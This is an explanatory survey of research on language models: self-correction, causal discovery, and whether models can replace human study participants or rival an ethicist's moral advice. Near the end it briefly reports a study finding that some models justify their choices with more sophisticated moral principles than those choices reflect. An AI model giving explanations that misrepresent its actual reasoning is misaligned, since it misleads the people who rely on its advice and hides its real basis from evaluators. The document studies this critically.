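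Meanwhile, developers began training models to correct themselves instead of only prompting them to. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for this that uses reinforcement learning. The same year, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, and said the training taught it to recognize and correct its mistakes. Widely used models now correct themselves in this way. The scores Huang and colleagues reported are for models from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

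That settles the practical question better than the original one, because Self-Refine was attractive for needing no training, and the progress since has come largely from training. Errors can also persist in models that reason at length. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a mistake in the first step strongly affects the final answer.

In February 2024, OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT that saves details from a user's conversations and uses them in later ones. Like MemPrompt, it changes the model's input rather than its parameters, but it mostly stores facts and preferences, whereas MemPrompt stored corrections of particular misunderstandings. The resemblance isn't evidence that OpenAI took the idea from MemPrompt. Madaan and colleagues pointed out that stored feedback can contain personal information, and the same privacy risk applies to ChatGPT's memory.

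### Papers published after the move to Microsoft

Two papers on related questions came out in 2025, when Tandon was already at Microsoft. Both began earlier, and their preprints list him at AI2, so calling them Microsoft work would be misleading.

The first, *First-Step Advantage* (Jain, Miller and colleagues, 2023), gave small models help at the start of a problem instead of criticism at the end. A larger model wrote the first step of a solution, up to the first equation, and the small model did the rest. On GSM8K, grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps, GPT-4's guidance raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 13.6% to 37.9%. This 24-point gain was the largest, followed by 17 points for Gemma-7B and 9 for Mistral-7B. Guidance from a larger model that was worse at math could lower accuracy. Phi-3-mini lost about 2 points when it followed LLaMA2-70B.

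GPT-4's first steps could have revealed the final answers, so the team checked 1,000 of them. In 999, the step's result didn't match the final answer. GPT-4 still solved part of each problem, though, possibly half of a two-step problem. The team's other method, in which a model first generates a question for itself about how to begin, is the fairer test of whether small models can start well by themselves.

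In one problem, a 34-year-old man has taken four vacations a year since he was 23 and gets one quilt block for each. Reasoning as usual, a model multiplied 4 by 34 and got 136 blocks. When it started by writing a question about how many years he had been taking vacations, it got 11 and then the right answer, 44. Starting with a question raised OLMo-7B's score on GSM8K by about 6 points and most other models' scores by less. Most of the 24-point gain therefore depended on help from a stronger model.

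The second paper, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024), examines whether models can identify what causes what. It studies OLMo and BLOOM, two models whose training text is public, and counts how often that text states a given causal relation. In OLMo's training text, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", 99 times. The models did best on the relations stated most often in their training text.

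Frequency alone might not explain this, because well-known relations may also be easier in other ways. To test its effect, the team invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", and trained OLMo further on documents that stated each one up to 1,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. When the documents also included reversed or negated versions, the model became less confident in the correct ones. This experiment is stronger evidence than the counts. The team averaged the counts over groups of relations, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is.

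The finding resembles the reporting bias that Tandon had encountered in his work on WebChild. A model that does best on what people write most often will be weakest on true relations that people seldom mention, which are the ones a scientist looking for new causes needs. In a second 2025 paper, Feng, Qu, Tandon and Gholamreza Haffari tried to overcome this limit with IRIS, a system that collects documents about a topic, extracts the variables in them, and combines statistical methods with a language model to find both known and new relations.

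*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), by other researchers, argues that feeding a model's causal claims into a statistical method undermines the guarantees that make the method trustworthy. How far this objection applies to IRIS depends on how many of its conclusions come from the documents it collects and how many come from what the model learned in training.

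## Can language models judge like people and stand in for them?

The feedback work included two ethical tasks, in which GPT-3 had to match the moral verdicts in a dataset. From 2023, Tandon and several psychologists studied the broader question of whether a model's moral judgments are close enough to people's for it to answer a study's questions in place of a human participant. Unlike people, a model can answer hundreds of questions without getting bored.

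### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a short July 2023 paper by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments with people's. It used scenarios that people had rated in five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The team gave the model 16 scenarios with their ratings as examples and had it rate 464 others from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Each prompt included four of the 16 examples, chosen at random, according to *How are Those AI Participants Doing Anyway?*, a blog post about such experiments. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95.

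Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 when they fall exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It equals the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. Doubling the model's ratings or adding a constant to them would not change the correlation, so a model can be far too harsh and still score 1. Easy contrasts also raise the correlation. When a list includes both rescuing a kitten and executing soldiers who have surrendered, a model can score fairly high just by telling good deeds from bad ones.

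Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, collected new ratings for 30 of the scenarios and showed that a high correlation can hide sizable differences between a model's ratings and people's. People gave −2.2 to copying a classmate's exam answers and −3.5 to shaking a crying baby so hard that it nearly died. GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at −3.8 and −4.0, even though its ratings across the 30 scenarios had a 0.99 correlation with people's.

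A correlation with average ratings also doesn't measure disagreement between people. Their ratings of the exam cheat had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini's ratings over ten runs. Dillion and colleagues looked at subgroups in one of their five datasets and found that GPT-3.5's ratings had correlations above 0.93 with those of each gender and age group. But one set of model ratings can match every group that well only if the groups' averages are fairly alike, so this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could reproduce a difference between groups.

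The scenarios had already appeared in print, so GPT-3.5 might have memorized them, a problem known as leakage. To check, the team gave it the opening of a scenario and compared its continuation with the original. The continuations differed, which suggests that it hadn't memorized the exact wording. This check can't rule out looser familiarity, such as from having read many similar scenarios. Recognizing an experiment does affect how models respond in some cases. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that models reproduced some classic psychological effects only when the prompt named the experiment.

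GPT-3.5 and people disagreed in two kinds of case. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggested that models have trouble when intuitions compete, such as team loyalty and good sportsmanship. They thought moral judgment might otherwise be easy for models, because it depends heavily on a few obvious features: intent, damage and a vulnerable victim. If so, the 0.95 is a poor guide to how well models would do in other areas of psychology.

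### What the authors claimed, and what critics objected to

Dillion and colleagues thought models would probably never fully replace human participants, and they called their result "just one anecdote". They expected models to be most accurate about Western English speakers, who wrote most of the training text, and useless for a people such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose culture is missing from it. Even within the United States, most models poorly represented people over 65 and the highly religious. They wrote that any one model "can act as only a single participant" because it tends to reduce many people's judgments to the most common opinion.

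They suggested three uses: refining hypotheses, trying out questions before a study, and checking results after collecting human data. Even then, a model's answers should change a researcher's estimate only slightly. Gray sounded bolder in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), where he asked why researchers would still need people if GPT gave the same answers. But he also warned there that the model averages people's responses "in a very opaque way".

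Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers, reports and products that proposed or tested replacing participants with AI. They classed ten as in favor, five as mixed (including Dillion and colleagues) and one as critical. Part of their own objection is about values and would apply even to a more accurate model, because research without participants gives people no chance to represent their interests or influence what researchers do.

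Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, found that none of the three suggested uses really replaces participants. Generating hypotheses never required participants, and checking human data requires already having it. They argued that a model can't replace people for trying out questions because it reads too well to misunderstand the ones that people would. This seems right, but it is an objection to the title of Dillion and colleagues' paper more than to its text, which had already described these uses as supplements.

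Harding and colleagues have a better argument against going further. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new scenario, researchers have to ask people to find out whether they really judge that way or the model is wrong. New scenarios are usually the ones worth studying, so using a model saves no work where researchers would most want it to. Harding and colleagues add that moral views change, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes on LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while a model's training text records only the past.

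Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, made a longer case, later published as *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. The alleged fallacies are:

- equating the prediction of text with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
- taking a match between answers as an explanation of human thought
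- describing models as if they had human minds
- reducing people to identity labels, such as "Black woman"
- using model data in place of human evidence.

Not all of these apply to the 2023 paper. Dillion and colleagues wrote about "the machine minds of LLMs", a phrase Lin quotes, but they didn't claim that matching answers explain human thought, and they said that nobody can be certain what happens inside a model. They also limited their claims about averages to certain populations. Lin gives a further reason to doubt such claims, because developers train models to be accurate, helpful and agreeable, and average people are often none of these. Dillion and colleagues barely discussed this problem.

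Lin also disputes the "single participant" remark, because researchers can prompt one model to answer as a teenager or a pensioner. Whether it portrays them accurately is a harder question. Otherwise, the two sides mostly agree. Lin accepts simulations as a research tool if researchers check them against human data, and thanks Dillion for comments on a draft.

### Can one model answer as many different people?

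Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), including Tandon, Dillion and Gray, tested this with *WorldValuesBench*, a benchmark based on the World Values Survey, which asked 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories questions such as how important leisure is to them. The model receives some facts about a participant and must predict that person's rating. The full dataset has more than 20 million examples, but the team's test used 36 questions and described participants only by country, urban or rural home, and education.

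To compare the spread of answers, the team put every rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the Wasserstein distance, W₁ = ∫|U − V|, where U and V are the cumulative distributions of the human and model answers. This is how far the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match people's. If everyone picks 1 on a four-point scale and the model always picks 2, the distance is one third. A distance of 0.2 could mean that 60% of the answers on such a scale are one step off, so the looser threshold below isn't very demanding.

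| Model | Questions with a distance below 0.2 | Questions with a distance below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | 11.1% | 0% |

Alpaca and Vicuna did worse than a baseline that spread its answers evenly over the scale. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral did better when the prompt included the participant's details, so they could adapt their answers to some extent, and "only a single participant" was too strong. The worry behind the phrase was still sound, because none of the four models reproduced the pattern of people's answers on a question where those answers were fairly evenly spread. At the stricter threshold, GPT-3.5 also matched urban participants better than rural ones.

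All four models are from 2023, so their scores are outdated, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the benchmark's 36 questions to check whether models give plausible answers when they play people from different cultures.

### How newer models do as stand-ins

Schröder and colleagues also changed a few words in each of their 30 scenarios to give it a different meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about −3.9. The model also rated a campaign to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners almost as highly as one to free the wrongfully convicted.

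On average, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. One of the four, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 retrained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Its ratings moved by 1.25 points, hardly more than the ordinary Llama's.

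Harding and colleagues described this situation, in which a model answers a new scenario wrongly and only human ratings reveal the error. Some of the new sentences are bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and a model might mistake them for typing errors, although the prompt said they weren't. None of the four models was among the strongest even in 2025, so current models may well handle the changes better.

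More capable models can still reach the same moral verdicts as people while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a doctor who either reports a colleague's fraudulent billing or keeps quiet. Like people, the models rated the doctor's character more highly after a report. But people saw the doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than the one who kept quiet, while every model rated the reporting doctor higher on this motive, by 0.65 to 3.5 points on a six-point scale. People also suspected the reporting doctor of more hostility toward the colleague, a difference mostly absent from the models' ratings. Psychologists who used any of the five models to study why people distrust whistleblowers would therefore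 get the wrong answer.

The same gap between overall results and finer detail appears in other experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects, such as one message persuading more people than another. The model reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as the reader's age.

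Some researchers now try to simulate particular individuals with "digital twins", models that receive a person's past answers and predict new ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes work in which twins reached an average accuracy of 71.7%. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and the twins' accuracy was 87.7% of people's own consistency. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects tested. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, predicted exact answers correctly about 56% to 57% of the time when it received a person's full survey record. A better summary of the record raised this to about 62%.

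Without such records, models do worse. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that no tested model could simulate participants' starting views. The models' simulated changes of mind resembled people's only when the researchers gave them realistic starting views.

A practical compromise is to ask the model all of the questions and people some of them, then use the human answers to correct the model's bias. Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, prefers this to relying on a high correlation, because even small errors can distort a result if they are larger for some groups than others. In the few demonstrations so far, the gain in effective sample size has been at most about 15%, so 100 participants plus a model are equivalent to at most about 115 participants. This is close to the "small adjustment" that Dillion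 and colleagues recommended in 2023. Trying out questions on models has also become popular. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve a study's design before people take part.

### Is a model's moral advice as good as an expert's?

The group also studied whether people value language models' moral reasoning, after studying whether models judge like people. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments written by GPT-3.5 or by other people. The participants rated GPT-3.5's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

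The raters also agreed with GPT-3.5's judgments more often than with other people's. This doesn't necessarily show expertise, since a model that outputs the most common opinion will agree with more people than a randomly chosen person does.

In the other study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of its higher ratings. Nobody told the raters that some of the advice came from AI, but they could often tell which advice did.

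The preprint claimed more than these ratings support. Its title said that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance", and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes its claim that models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title says only that the model "rivals" the ethicist in *perceived* expertise. This is more accurate, because both studies measured what readers thought of a text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it was "wrongheaded" to trust the casual judgment of crowd workers over Appiah's. A reader in a hurry may reject an answer that Appiah considered carefully.

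Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, answered part of this objection by also asking academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. These experts preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 55.5% of the time, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from an even split. The team used only columns published after GPT-4's release, while some columns in the 2025 study may have been in GPT-4o's training text.

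In their main experiment, with 642 members of the public, Meincke and colleagues tested how much the source of advice matters. Before seeing any advice, people preferred to get it from an AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. When they saw both pieces of advice, they picked the AI's 46.8% of the time with the sources labeled and 53.7% of the time without labels. The rise from 27.4% is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The seven-point effect of the labels is easier to interpret, and it suggests that GPT-4o's lead in the 2025 study would have been smaller if the raters had known who wrote what.

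Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested whether four models, including GPT-4o, give consistent moral advice. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", a bias people didn't show, so rewording a question could reverse their recommendation even though the choice was logically the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers.

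People rated AI advice highly, including in the comparison with an ethicist, but Maier told Dolan this doesn't mean that the advice "is actually more sound". An adviser whose recommendation depends on whether the question invites a yes or a no fails a basic test of expertise, however well it writes. But the tests measured verdicts on set questions, and the bias might be weaker in a long letter of advice that weighs both sides.

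Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but neither Centaur nor the version without that training did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites similar evidence that this training makes models behave less like people. Training a model to be a more agreeable adviser may therefore make it a worse stand-in for people.

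More direct tests of moral reasoning have produced mixed results. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller ones reason well under better test conditions. But *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that some models justify their choices with more advanced moral principles than the choices reflect. People who rate only how good an explanation sounds could easily miss this mismatch.
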